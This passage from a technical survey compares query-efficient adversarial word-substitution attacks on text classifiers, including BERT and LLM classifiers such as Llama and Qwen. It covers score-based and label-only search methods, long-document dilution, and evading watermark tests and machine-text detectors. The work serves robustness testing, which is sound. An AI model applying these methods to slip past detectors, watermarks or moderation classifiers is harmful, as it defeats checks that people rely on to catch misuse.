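*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) saves queries by deleting blocks of words to find the influential ones. The search splits a text into parts, for example three, deletes each in turn and continues with the part whose deletion lowers the score most. Once the part is small enough, the search deletes its words one at a time. In a 200-word text with a threshold of 20 words, finding one influential word takes about 17 queries, compared with 200 for deleting every word individually. But a long review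 needs many replacements, and the attack must find another word for each.

The reported saving of up to 25.8% is therefore less impressive than it looks. The paper illustrates it with a fall from 484 to 362 queries for a small BERT-like model on IMDB, but the 484 is for an earlier block-deletion method. Ordinary deletion of single words needed 425, so the saving over it is 15%. Against Llama 3, the largest reduction on IMDB was from 430 to 415 queries, and all the versions that split the review by sentence used more queries than ordinary deletion. The experiments set no query cap and average only over successful attacks.

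### Learning which words matter during the search

Bayesian optimization chooses each query using the results of earlier ones. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the scores of the texts queried so far. For any text not yet submitted, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The search submits the texts with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, which favours texts with a high predicted score or high uncertainty.

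The prediction depends on how similar two texts are. Lee and colleagues define similarity as a product over word positions, where a position contributes 1 if the words match and exp(−1/β) if they differ. Each position has its own β, which the model estimates from the scores. If β is 0.5, changing that word reduces the similarity to 0.14, so the model predicts a large change in score. If β is 5, the similarity only falls to 0.82, and the model predicts little change. The search therefore estimates each word's importance as it runs, instead of using queries to rank the words at the start.

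The computation needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of answers. Lee and colleagues therefore divide a long text into blocks of consecutive words, search one block at a time and fit the model to a small, varied sample of past answers. Each block has its own query limit, so the maximum number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the text's length. When the search succeeds, they use a second stage to look for a version with fewer changes.

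They compared the method with each rival under that rival's search space and query budget. The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp, with queries averaged over all attacked texts.

| Rival and its search space | Rival: success | Queries | Bayesian optimization: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, word vectors | 93.5% | 461 | 99.8% | 319 |
| PWWS, WordNet | 94.3% | 1,036 | 99.2% | 486 |
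| Particle swarm, HowNet | 98.8% | 86,611 | 98.8% | 283 |
| Attention and hashing, word vectors | 94.7% | 550 | 99.8% | 403 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to genetic algorithms. Particle swarm, the other population method, needed about 300 times as many queries as Bayesian optimization to reach the same success rate. The attention-and-hashing method had already matched the genetic attack with a small fraction of its queries, and Bayesian optimization beat that method on both success rate and query count. Lee and colleagues did not run the genetic algorithm, so the ranking of Bayesian optimization above it is indirect.

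Many of the remaining queries go toward reducing the number of edits. On film-review sentences with WordNet substitutes, finding a successful text took 25 queries on average, and the second stage, which reduces the edits, brought the total to 94. A tester who only wants to know whether an adversarial example exists can skip that stage. The method also needs more computation on the tester's own machine, though Lee and colleagues still found it faster than PWWS against a large target model.

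### GAversary's results

GAversary's results appear to show the opposite. Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and A2T, which both rank words and replace them in order. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | MR: accuracy | Words changed | Queries | AG News: accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | – | – | 95.1% | – | – |
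| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

On MR, these accuracies correspond to success rates of 77% for GAversary, 57% for BAE and 29% for A2T. GAversary also did best against two older kinds of neural network, reducing their accuracy on MR to 5.8% and 7.0%.

The search alone doesn't explain the gap. GAversary has looser constraints than BAE and changed about one and a half times as many words, so its search space is larger. The benchmark of Yoo and colleagues shows how much the search space can affect results. Singh and colleagues did not run greedy search or word importance ranking with GAversary's own edits, which would have separated the effect of the search algorithm from that of the search space.

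The query counts are also hard to compare. Singh and colleagues say that A2T ranks words with gradients, so its count of 18 queries isn't for a black-box attack.

Singh and colleagues report two population sizes for GAversary, 60 and 20, but their reported average of 133 queries on MR is very hard to reconcile with completing a starting population of 60. If each of the five starting mutations per member submits four candidates, as in the 2018 algorithm, the starting population takes 1,200 queries with 60 members and 400 with 20. Even at one query per mutation, it would take 300 or 100. An average of 133 is plausible if a population of 20 often succeeds at the start, or if the search stops as soon as any mutation flips the label.

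Failures make the discrepancy larger. With 20 members, a run that fails after the 30 generations listed in the settings submits at least 20 + 30 × 20 = 620 texts, counting each child only once and ignoring the cache. On AG News, 77% of the attacks on BERT failed, so the failures alone should bring the average to about 477 queries, but the reported average is 218. Either the average leaves out failed attacks, or the count misses some queries, or most failed runs ended early. Until this is checked against the published code, "twice as many queries as BAE" is not a reliable measure of how many queries GAversary uses.

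Running time matters as well as the number of queries. BAE runs its own language model to propose words, which slows it down. It took 1,484 seconds to attack a set of film-review sentences classified by BERT, and GAversary took 1,547. Against the smallest classifier, BAE took 666 seconds and GAversary took 66. For people who test a small classifier on their own hardware, running time may matter more than the number of queries, and Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for this kind of offline test. They leave early stopping and caching to future work.

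### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) compares a small genetic algorithm with greedy search on a related problem, attacking LIME, a tool that explains a classifier's decision by listing the words that influenced it. The goal was to change the explanation without changing the classifier's label. With a population of ten and ten generations, the genetic algorithm took about 250% more time per text than greedy search.

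Under one strict measure of change, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 24% of a set of short tweets and greedy search on none. Under another, greedy search succeeded more often, 65% to 53%. With about 20 texts per data set, differences of this size can amount to two or three texts. The genetic algorithm also had more time, so the comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of a fixed budget.

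Most recent work that fixes the budget is on label-only attacks. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares its method with seven earlier label-only attacks, some of them genetic, under a limited budget and then across a range of budgets. Guo and colleagues define the problem as finding the most natural and faithful adversarial text within a set number of queries. Attacks with score access also need to be compared under a fixed budget, which the 2025 comparison of block-deletion methods did not do.

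A fair test of a genetic algorithm with access to the target's scores would apply the same permitted edits and constraints to every search and count every submitted text as a query, including those from failed attacks. It would adjust the population size to each budget and repeat the run with several random seeds. It would then plot success rate against number of queries and report the share of words changed. The plot should include random order, a baseline that uses no queries to rank words, and word importance ranking, which is the method to beat.

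A comparison at a fixed budget should let the simpler searches use their leftover queries. On a 150-word review with five substitutes per word, a ranking search ends after at most 900 queries, even if the budget is 2,000. The remaining 1,100 are enough for 13 generations of a genetic algorithm with 20 members and four substitutes per mutation. Testers can run the ranking search first and use the genetic algorithm only on the texts it fails to flip, which saves queries on texts that need only a few replacements.

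## Searching when only the label is returned

With label-only access, all edited versions of a text have the same fitness until one crosses the decision boundary and changes the label. Until then, selection picks parents at random.

Random edits do flip labels, though, if there are enough of them. The hard part is flipping the label with few edits. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, who later built the attention-and-hashing ranking, therefore reversed the problem in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*. Their attack starts from a heavily edited text that already fools the target model and makes it more like the original while the label stays wrong:

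maximise Sim(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original text, x′ an edited version, f the target model's label and Sim the sentence similarity. Computing the similarity takes no queries, so the attack uses them only to check the constraint that a less heavily edited text still fools the model.

### From a wrong label back towards the original

The attack has three stages.

1. **Random replacement.** The program picks 30% of the words at random and swaps them one by one for random synonyms, querying the model after each swap. It stops when the label flips. The synonyms are a word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, minus those with a different part of speech.
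2. **Word restoration.** The program puts each original word back on its own and checks whether the label stays wrong. It then restores the words that passed, starting with those that leave the text most similar to the original, and stops before the correct label would return.
3. **Genetic search.** The program evolves the remaining edits, with similarity to the original as the fitness.

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "A clever film with a moving final scene and a good score" positive. The random stage changes "film" to "flick", "clever" to "shrewd" and "moving" to "stirring", and the label flips to negative at the third change. Restoring "film" leaves the label negative, but restoring "clever" or "moving" makes it positive again, so the program restores only "film".

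The genetic search then builds one member for each word that is still changed. It first tries the original word, and if that restores the correct label, it tries every synonym and keeps the most similar one that still leaves the text misclassified. One member might get "smart" in place of "shrewd", and another "touching" in place of "stirring". Crossover can combine the two into "A smart film with a touching final scene and a good score". If the classifier still labels this child "negative", it is better than both parents; otherwise the program discards it.

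The published selection rule only slightly favors candidates with higher similarity, because it is a softmax over the similarities with no temperature scaling. If the similarities in a population run from 0.80 to 0.89, the best member is only 9% more likely to become a parent than the worst. The algorithm also draws just one pair of parents per generation and makes all 29 children from it.

An ablation on BERT shows what each stage contributes. The last column converts the IMDB percentages into words for a 215-word review.

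| Stages used | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | Yelp: words changed | Words in an average IMDB review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement only | 20.1% | 0.60 | 24.3% | 43 |
| With word restoration | 6.0% | 0.80 | 9.7% | 13 |
| With genetic search | 4.2% | 0.81 | 7.2% | 9 |
| With both | 3.1% | 0.89 | 6.7% | 7 |

Restoration alone removes 30 of the 43 edits and needs very few queries. The genetic search alone does slightly better because each mutation also tries the original word first, but without restoration it runs at least five times slower and usually gets stuck in a local optimum. When run after restoration, it removes about six more edits and improves the similarity of those that remain.

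The full label-only attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.0% to 1.1%. TextFooler, which uses the model's scores, cut it to 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words, about twice as many as the label-only attack. These results don't show that labels are more useful than scores, because the label-only attack had no query cap or minimum similarity, and TextFooler stops at its first success without going back to undo edits. Testers with score access could add a stage to their own search, genetic or otherwise, that restores original words where possible.

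People who labelled a sample of the edited texts agreed with the original label for 96% of the IMDB reviews and 92% of the SNLI pairs.

### What the population costs

The researchers reported no query counts, but the description of the algorithm allows an estimate. For a 215-word review with the edit counts above, the upper limits are:

| Step | Most queries |
|---|---|
| Randomly replacing 43 words | 43 |
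| Testing whether each original word can return | 43 |
| Restoring 30 words, plus the attempt that fails | 31 |
| Starting population: 13 words × 51 | 663 |
| One generation: 29 children × 52 | 1,508 |

Each mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and one for each of 50 synonyms, and each child needs one more to check the result of crossover. The part-of-speech filter lowers these numbers. Even so, the steps before the first generation can take 780 queries, so a budget of 1,000 may run out before crossover produces anything useful.

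Many of these queries are avoidable. The mutation step queries every synonym and then keeps the most similar one that leaves the text misclassified. Computing similarity requires no queries, so the program could instead submit the synonyms in order of similarity, stop at the first that leaves the text misclassified, and get the same result. *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar order in an attack without a population.

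*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) objects to using a population at all. A single text gives a genetic algorithm too little to work with, so it must first build a population and then repeat the same operations for every member. Under a tight budget, the queries run out before the texts improve much. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) raises a second objection, that a poor substitution can survive across generations because children inherit their parents' words.

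The LeapAttack experiments also measured how many queries the genetic attack uses before it stops improving. Against BERT, it used 10,004 queries on the long reviews in IMDB and 1,905 on the single sentences in MR, compared with 2,795 and 750 for LeapAttack. A budget of 1,000 is therefore about a tenth of what the genetic attack needs on IMDB and about half of what it needs on MR. Short texts have few changed words left after restoration, so the starting population is small and takes few queries to build.

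### Three attacks that improve a single text

TextHoaxer begins with the same random replacement but then keeps only one edited text. It represents the edits as a matrix with one row per word, where row i is the difference pᵢ between the vector of the substitute and that of the original word. An unchanged word has a row of zeros. The attack minimises

L = −Sim(x, x′) + 0.1 × Σ‖pᵢ‖² + 0.1 × Σ|γᵢ|

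where γᵢ is the magnitude of row i. The second term favours substitutes close to the original word, and the third pushes small edits to zero, which restores the original word. In each round, the program nudges the matrix in a random direction, converts the result to the nearest synonyms and checks whether the new text is more similar to the original. If it is, the matrix moves in the direction of the nudge, and otherwise it moves the opposite way. With 1,000 queries against BERT, TextHoaxer changed 5.2% of the words in IMDB reviews and the genetic attack 5.6%. On MR, the figures were 11.9% and 14.5%. When people ranked the output of six attacks by similarity to 20 original texts, TextHoaxer and the genetic attack tied with an average rank of 3.39.

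LeapAttack replaces the random nudges with real words. It first restores original words to bring the text close to the decision boundary. For each word that is still changed, it then submits five random synonyms and gives each a value of +1 if the model still misclassifies the text and −1 if it doesn't. It subtracts the average of the five values from each one and uses the results as weights for the vector differences between the synonyms and the current word. The weighted sum estimates the direction that leads furthest into the wrong label, and the attack picks the synonym closest to that direction. If all five synonyms get the same value, every weight is zero and the queries reveal no direction, so the attack depends on staying near the boundary. Without the restoration step, the share of changed words in IMDB reviews rose from 2.9% to 13.6% against a convolutional text classifier.

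*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) changed the restoration step to recalculate the order after every restored word. For each word still changed, it then submits five random synonyms and keeps the one that gives the most similar text while still fooling the model. It scores the similarity of five synonyms of the word it kept, without querying the model, and uses the scores to estimate which direction in the vector space improves the text. It then picks a synonym of the original word in that direction, again checking that the label stays wrong. An extended version, *HQA-Attack* (2024), gives the worst case for restoration as n(n + 1)/2 queries for n changed words. With 43 changed words, that is 946 queries, nearly a whole budget of 1,000, although restoration should usually take far fewer.

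The table shows the share of words that each attack changed with 1,000 queries against BERT, as reported in the HQA-Attack experiments.

| Test set | Genetic attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.5% | 11.9% | 14.6% | 11.1% |
| AG News | 17.8% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| IMDB | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

All four attacks share the same random start, so they have the same success rate by design. In this kind of comparison, the genetic search can only improve texts that already succeed. The success rates would differ if the rules also capped the number of changed words.

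The gap between the genetic attack and its rivals is smaller than the objection suggests. On IMDB, the genetic attack is less than a percentage point from TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, and on MR it is slightly ahead of LeapAttack. The ranking also depends on the budget. In the LeapAttack experiments, TextHoaxer stopped improving on IMDB after 1,416 queries, with 4.9% of the words changed, while the genetic attack went on to reach 3.3%. A population can therefore help on long texts if the budget allows thousands of queries. But using a single text instead of a population, LeapAttack reached 2.9% with far fewer queries, and SSPAttack reached 2.5%.

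The HQA-Attack ablation again shows how much restoration matters. Against the convolutional network on IMDB, random replacement alone changed 31.0% of the words. Restoration followed by random swaps lowered this to 3.9%, and the full method lowered it to 3.3%. With restoration removed, the method changed 17.2%.

### Sampling under small budgets

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues published an attack called LBA (Low-query Budget hard-label Attack), which replaces the population with sampling. It starts like the other attacks, with random replacement and restoration. It then repeatedly proposes putting a random synonym at one of the positions changed at the start. Before submitting each new text, the program decides whether it is worth a query, using only the tester's own machine.

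The decision follows Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Each text gets a score that multiplies two parts:

- **Importance of the position.** The program counts how often each position has been among the changed words in texts that fooled the model. It converts the counts to weights with a softmax, so a position with three more successes than another gets about 20 times its weight.
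- **Quality of the text.** This is a weighted sum of sentence similarity (0.25), the reduction in changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10), which measures how improbable a language model finds the text.

A proposal that scores better than the current text is more likely to pass, but a random draw lets some worse ones through, which helps the search leave a local optimum. Only proposals that pass go to the target model. If the model misclassifies one, the program tries to restore more of the original words. Unlike greedy search, LBA can return to a position it has already changed.

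In the printed formula, the perplexity term is larger for less natural texts, so its positive weight mistakenly favors them. This term has the smallest weight of the four, and the published code may differ from the formula.

Guo and colleagues set three budgets for each test set, based on the average number of queries TextFooler needs on that set. The budgets per text are 50, 100 and 150 queries for MR, 100, 200 and 300 for AG News, 200, 400 and 600 for Yelp, and 400, 700 and 1,000 for IMDB. They include the queries used for the random start. Each test uses 500 texts. The table gives the proportion of words changed in attacks on BERT and the success rate, which is the same for all the label-only attacks.

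| Test set and budget | Success rate | Genetic attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 90.7% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| MR, 100 | 93.6% | 27.2% | 16.9% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| MR, 150 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 15.8% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| IMDB, 400 | 87.3% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 4.2% |
| IMDB, 700 | 88.8% | 19.9% | 10.0% | 10.9% | 14.0% | 3.9% |
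| IMDB, 1,000 | 93.3% | 18.8% | 8.8% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

The genetic attack ranks last in every row, and LBA's lead is largest on long reviews and at small budgets. On MR with 150 queries, HQA-Attack comes within about two points of LBA. The same ranking holds on AG News and Yelp. Against Llama 2, an open-weight language model used as a classifier, LBA changed 12.9% of the words in Yelp reviews with 200 queries, compared with 27.9% for the best competing attack.

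Within 50 queries, TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of MR sentences despite having access to the scores, while the label-only attacks succeeded on 90.7%. TextFooler uses many of its queries to rank words and enforces a minimum similarity to the original, whereas the label-only attacks edit at random until the label changes. Withholding scores therefore doesn't prevent an attack, though the resulting texts are often heavily edited.

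Guo and colleagues also tested the method on MR with each part of the score removed in turn. LBA changed 16.6% of the words without position importance and 19.6% without quality, compared with 14.0% for the full method. They say this test used 100 queries, but 14.0% is their main result for 50 queries.

Ten volunteers judged the sentiment of 50 edited texts per attack and test set. On IMDB, with 700 queries, they correctly labeled 64.4% of the genetic attack's texts and 90.6% of LBA's. The other three attacks scored between 86.9% and 88.6%, so LBA's lead over TextHoaxer is only one text in 50. On MR, with 100 queries, the figures were 62.8% for the genetic attack and 70.4% for LBA. Even the best of these attacks often changed or obscured the sentiment of short sentences with two possible labels. The volunteers didn't label the unedited texts, so their normal error rate is unknown.

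The HQA-Attack researchers ran a similar trial with 50 texts and ten volunteers, who correctly labelled 84.4% of the genetic attack's IMDB texts and 93.6% of the originals. The 20-point difference from Guo and colleagues' trial is consistent with the genetic attack having changed far fewer words in the HQA-Attack experiments.

### Why 3.1% became 18.8%

The genetic attack changed 3.1% of the words in IMDB reviews in the 2020 paper, but 18.8% in Guo and colleagues' test with 1,000 queries. The query budget explains only part of the difference. The attack changed 3.3% of the words after about 10,000 queries in the LeapAttack experiments and 5.6% with 1,000 queries in the TextHoaxer experiments. The smaller budget therefore explains at most two or three percentage points, and something else in the setup must explain the other 13.

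Several details differ:

- **Which queries count.** Guo and colleagues count the random start. The SSPAttack paper refers to an "optimizing budget", which suggests that its limit leaves the start out, and the TextHoaxer paper doesn't settle the point. By the estimate above, the start and restoration take only about 120 queries on IMDB, too few to explain the gap.
- **The target model.** Guo and colleagues attacked the BERT classifier supplied with TextAttack, while the earlier papers used the 2020 paper's own models. The target can matter a great deal. With 1,000 queries on IMDB, HQA-Attack changed 3.6% of the words against BERT, 6.1% against T5 and 10.0% against DeBERTa, two newer language models.
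- **Which texts enter the average.** The 2020 paper discarded texts with more than 25% of the words changed, which lowers the average. Guo and colleagues describe no such filter.
- **How well restoration worked.** Restoration alone reached 6.0% in 2020. A figure of 18.8% is closer to the 17.2% that HQA-Attack reached with restoration switched off, so the step may have had little effect in Guo and colleagues' runs of the genetic attack.

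The last explanation is a guess that only a rerun with the published code could confirm. The rivals also did worse in Guo and colleagues' tests than in earlier ones. HQA-Attack went from 3.6% to 10.1%, LeapAttack from 5.0% to 9.3%, and TextHoaxer from 5.2% to 8.8%. LBA's 3.7% is no better than the figure HQA-Attack's developers reported for their own method. LBA clearly beat its rivals in one set of experiments run by its own developers, but the size of its advantage elsewhere is uncertain.

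The same evidence still reasonably supports the argument against using a population. The genetic attack ranked last on IMDB in both setups and never beat the best single-text method at the same budget.

### Running several attacks in sequence

The attacks compared so far may succeed on different texts. In OASIS (August 2026), Chen and colleagues run three label-only attacks in turn, each starting from the original text, within a shared budget of 1,000 queries. A result counts as a success only if it changes at most 10% of the words and has a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, so the success rate now depends on the quality of the edits.

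Their genetic algorithm selected a sequence of HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. The last two also use population-based search. VIWHard finds vulnerable words with a separately trained model, without querying the target, then takes substitutes from a masked language model and improves the text with a genetic algorithm. The sequence therefore resembles the one suggested for score access, in that genetic search comes last.

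The table shows success rates on SST-2. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 both with and without training for the task.

| Target model | Full sequence | HQA-Attack alone | VIWHard alone | TextHacker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.3% | 36.5% | 32.9% | 22.4% |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% | 43.8% | 25.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | 42.0% | 37.5% | 17.7% | 18.7% |
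| Qwen2.5, not trained for the task | 48.7% | 18.5% | 45.4% | 17.1% |

The sequence's gain over its best single member ranges from 1 point on DistilBERT to 16 on the convolutional network. The last row is the strongest evidence for using a sequence. HQA-Attack is the strongest member on the other three targets but does badly against the untrained Qwen2.5, where VIWHard makes up for it. A tester who doesn't know in advance which attack suits a target can protect against a bad choice by running more than one.

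One result casts doubt on the smaller gains. Chen and colleagues also built a sequence by hand from the three attacks that did best alone, starting with HQA-Attack. On Yahoo questions, against the trained Qwen2.5, this sequence succeeded on 49.5% of the texts, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. The sequence should do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone, because the first attack can use the whole budget and the later ones can only add successes. Either the results vary by several points between runs, or HQA-Attack ran under different settings inside the sequence. Either way, a gain of 1 to 5 points over HQA-Attack is too small to credit to the sequence. A cleaner test would save HQA-Attack's result for each text and count only the extra texts that the later attacks flip.

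## Why long documents are hard

IMDB reviews average a little over 200 words, and most published attacks have not been tested on anything longer. Essays, news articles and reports often run to 1,000 words or more. A search can fail on such a text because no adversarial example exists within the allowed edits, or because one exists but the query budget runs out before the search finds it.

For ordinary classifiers, the main difficulty is usually the query budget. A longer text has more places to edit, and a cap set as a percentage of the words allows more changes. Lee and colleagues ran the same rival attacks against BERT on film-review sentences averaging 18 words (MR) and on IMDB reviews averaging 243. The table converts their percentages of changed words into approximate word counts.

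| Attack | MR: success | Words changed | Queries | IMDB: success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 89.2% | 4 | 115 | 99.1% | 21 | 712 |
| PWWS | 82.0% | 3 | 143 | 97.6% | 11 | 1,672 |
| Particle swarm | 90.9% | 3 | 6,299 | 100% | 9 | 113,343 |

The reviews are 13 times as long as the sentences. Every attack succeeded more often on the reviews but needed three to six times as many edits. The number of queries rose sixfold for TextFooler and eighteenfold for particle swarm, a population method. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler uses two to eight queries per word, with fewer per word on longer texts.

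Edits to a long text can also leave its message unchanged. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) presents a benchmark for classifiers that judge whether content is trustworthy, and includes a manual check of the 20 best edited texts for each task. In 13 of the 20 news articles, the edits altered only a few minor sentences. Replies in Twitter threads rarely repeat the first post, and the edits substantially changed the meaning of 8 of the 20 threads.

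### How many words a genetic algorithm can change

The 2018 algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues changes one word per mutation, which limits how far it can move from the original. Suppose two parents carry a and b edits and share s of them. Under uniform crossover, a child always inherits the shared edits and inherits each of the others with probability one half. On average it carries

s + (a − s)/2 + (b − s)/2 = (a + b)/2

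edits, the same as its average parent. Crossover therefore adds no edits on average, and mutation adds one. Members start with one edit, so after 20 generations they carry about 21. That is 21% of a 100-word text but only 2% of a 1,000-word one.

Selection can raise this number, because members with more edits tend to be fitter and become parents more often. When the chance of selection is proportional to fitness F, the average parent carries

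mean(n) + Cov(F, n) / mean(F)

edits, where n is a member's number of edits and Cov is the covariance. In a favourable case, every edit adds equally to fitness and no two members share an edit. Repeating the calculation for 20 generations then gives about 35 edits instead of 21. Real populations gain less, since their members descend from the same few parents and share many edits. Even 35 edits are only 3.5% of a 1,000-word text.

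The published results fit this estimate. Alzantot and colleagues cut their reviews to 100 words and changed 14.7% of the words on average, or about 15, which takes about 14 generations. They allowed changes to at most 20% of the words and ran the search for at most 20 generations. On a 100-word text, the search reaches both limits at almost the same point. On a 1,000-word text, the 20% cap would allow 200 changes, but the search would still stop at about 21.

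The next table estimates the query budget for longer texts if the attack must change 5% of the words, which is within the range of the IMDB results above. The estimates assume four substitutes per mutation, stored scores and one new edit per generation, and use the number of queries per generation worked out earlier. The last column gives the budget for word importance ranking by deletion, also with four substitutes per word.

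| Length in words | Share changed after 20 generations | Edits needed at 5% | Queries, 60 members | Queries, 20 members | Queries, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.5% | 10 | 2,364 | 764 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 50 | 11,804 | 3,804 | 1,200 |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 250 | 59,004 | 19,004 | 6,000 |

If a text needs 15% of its words changed, the genetic algorithm's figures roughly triple. They fall if selection speeds up the accumulation of edits, or if the share of words that must change keeps shrinking with length, as it did between MR and IMDB. Continued shrinkage is not a reliable assumption for texts as long as 5,000 words.

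Yoo and colleagues allowed 20 generations, so a search on a 1,000-word text can stop with only 2% of the words changed. A failure after so few changes is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

### Dilution

The share of words an attack must change also depends on how the target model combines evidence from different parts of the text. The sentiment classifier that Alzantot and colleagues attacked averages the network's outputs over all words before it picks a label. One word's output makes up 1% of that average in a 100-word review and 0.1% in a 1,000-word text. Changing a word also affects the outputs for nearby words, so its influence is larger than these figures, but it still shrinks as the text grows.

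Each edit also has less effect on likelihood statistics in a longer text. In the earlier example, replacing one token lowered the average log-probability of a 200-token text by 0.03. In a 5,000-token text, the same replacement lowers it by 0.0012, which usually won't show if the interface rounds to two decimals.

To evade a watermark test, a search must replace more tokens in a longer text, and also a larger share of them. At a z-score threshold of 4, a 200-token text with 55% green tokens needs 36 replacements, or 18% of its tokens. A 5,000-token text with the same proportion starts with a z-score of 49 and needs 1,378 replacements, or 28%. The longer text contains more evidence, so a smaller percentage surplus of green tokens is enough to flag it.

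Experiments show that a likelihood-based detector also benefits from longer texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of machine-written texts at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human ones. When the texts were cut to 50 words, it caught only 32%, and its false positive rate stayed at 1%.

Dilution also weakens selection, because a softmax gives nearly equal selection probabilities to members with nearly equal fitness. Each generation then adds about one edit, without the extra edits that stronger selection would have added.

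Results on the credibility benchmark suggest that how evidence is spread through a text can matter more than the text's length. The table shows the results for the genetic algorithm and BERT-Attack, averaged over four classifiers with no set query limit. The text lengths come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), which uses the same benchmark.

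| Texts | Average words | Genetic: success | Queries | BERT-Attack: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, checked for propaganda | 24 | 84% | 887 | 72% | 76 |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 77% | 846 | 83% | 153 |
| Twitter threads, checked for rumours | 320 | 53% | 2,605 | 62% | 860 |
| News articles, checked for partisan bias | 709 | 81% | 1,741 | 90% | 910 |

The threads are less than half as long as the articles, yet both attacks succeeded less often on them. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* gives dilution as a possible reason, since each post in a thread may carry its own sign of whether the story is credible. Twitter's unusual language may also have made good substitutes harder to find.

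The genetic algorithm's success rate on news reached 81%, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that very extensive searches, especially the genetic algorithm, become unfeasible for longer content. However, the genetic algorithm used almost twice as many queries as BERT-Attack, and its edited articles were less similar in meaning to the originals (0.48 against 0.63). The classifiers were also fairly weak on news, with F-scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) between 0.71 and 0.78. A more confident classifier would probably take more edits to fool.

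### Truncated texts and scoring by window

Many classifiers cannot process a long text all at once. Models like BERT usually accept at most 512 or 1,024 tokens, and software often drops the rest. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, 512 tokens cover roughly the first 390 words, or 55% of a 709-word article. The benchmark's classifiers have a limit of 512 tokens, so its results for news articles partly reflect performance on only the opening halves.

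Truncation shortens the search if the tester knows where the cut is, but wastes queries otherwise. Without this knowledge, a ranking search on a 709-word article would delete some 320 words that the classifier never processes, and nearly half of all random mutations would land on such words. The tester can find the cut in about ten queries by deleting the end of the text, checking whether the score changes, and halving the uncertain stretch each time. Rounded scores can mislead this test because deleting text that barely affects the score looks the same as deleting text past the cut.

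Truncation also flatters the perturbation rate. Twenty changes are 2.8% of a 709-word article but 5.1% of the 390 words that the classifier reads.

Other systems split the text into windows, score each window and combine the scores. Suppose a 5,000-word text has 20 windows of 250 words, each with a score of 0.95, and the search can lower a window's score to 0.05 by changing 5% of its words.

If the system averages the window scores, an edit that lowers one window's score by 0.10 lowers the document's score by 0.005. The search has to lower the scores of 11 of the 20 windows to get the average below 0.5, which takes about 140 edits. Crossover suits this case because a child can inherit both gains from parents that lowered the scores of different windows.

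If the system uses the highest window score instead, the search has to fix all 20 windows, which takes about 250 edits. The document's score also depends only on the worst window, so edits elsewhere don't change it. For example, if one version fixes window 3 and another fixes window 7, but window 12 remains the highest, both score the same as the original and the genetic algorithm can't favor either of them.

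Whether an adversarial example exists can depend on how the classifier combines its results across windows. Suppose a document has 20 windows, and the search can make each one evade detection with an independent probability of 95%. If the classifier flags a text for any suspicious window, the search must succeed on all 20, which happens only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the classifier averages, the search needs only 11 and would almost always succeed. Length therefore protects the first kind of classifier much more than the second.

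Testers who own the classifier can save queries by reading the window scores directly. When windows don't overlap, an edit in one doesn't affect the others, so a single query can test a different edit in every window. If each window has its own population of 20, making 13 edits in every window takes about 1,000 document queries, compared with the 19,004 in the table above. This saves little computation per document, because the classifier still has to process every window.

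*IDT* (2024), which presents a method for hiding a writer's private traits from a classifier, tested attacks on essays longer than the usual input limit. It split the essays into five-sentence chunks, and every attack had more difficulty with these than with single sentences. Each attack had to fool one classifier without affecting a second, so the result may not carry over to ordinary attacks.

### Remedies and their costs

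Ranking the words first directs the edits where they matter. Yoo and colleagues call it the most practical choice for texts longer than a few sentences, but ranking a 1,000-word text takes 1,000 queries before the first edit. Maheshwary and colleagues designed their attention-based ranking partly to avoid these queries.

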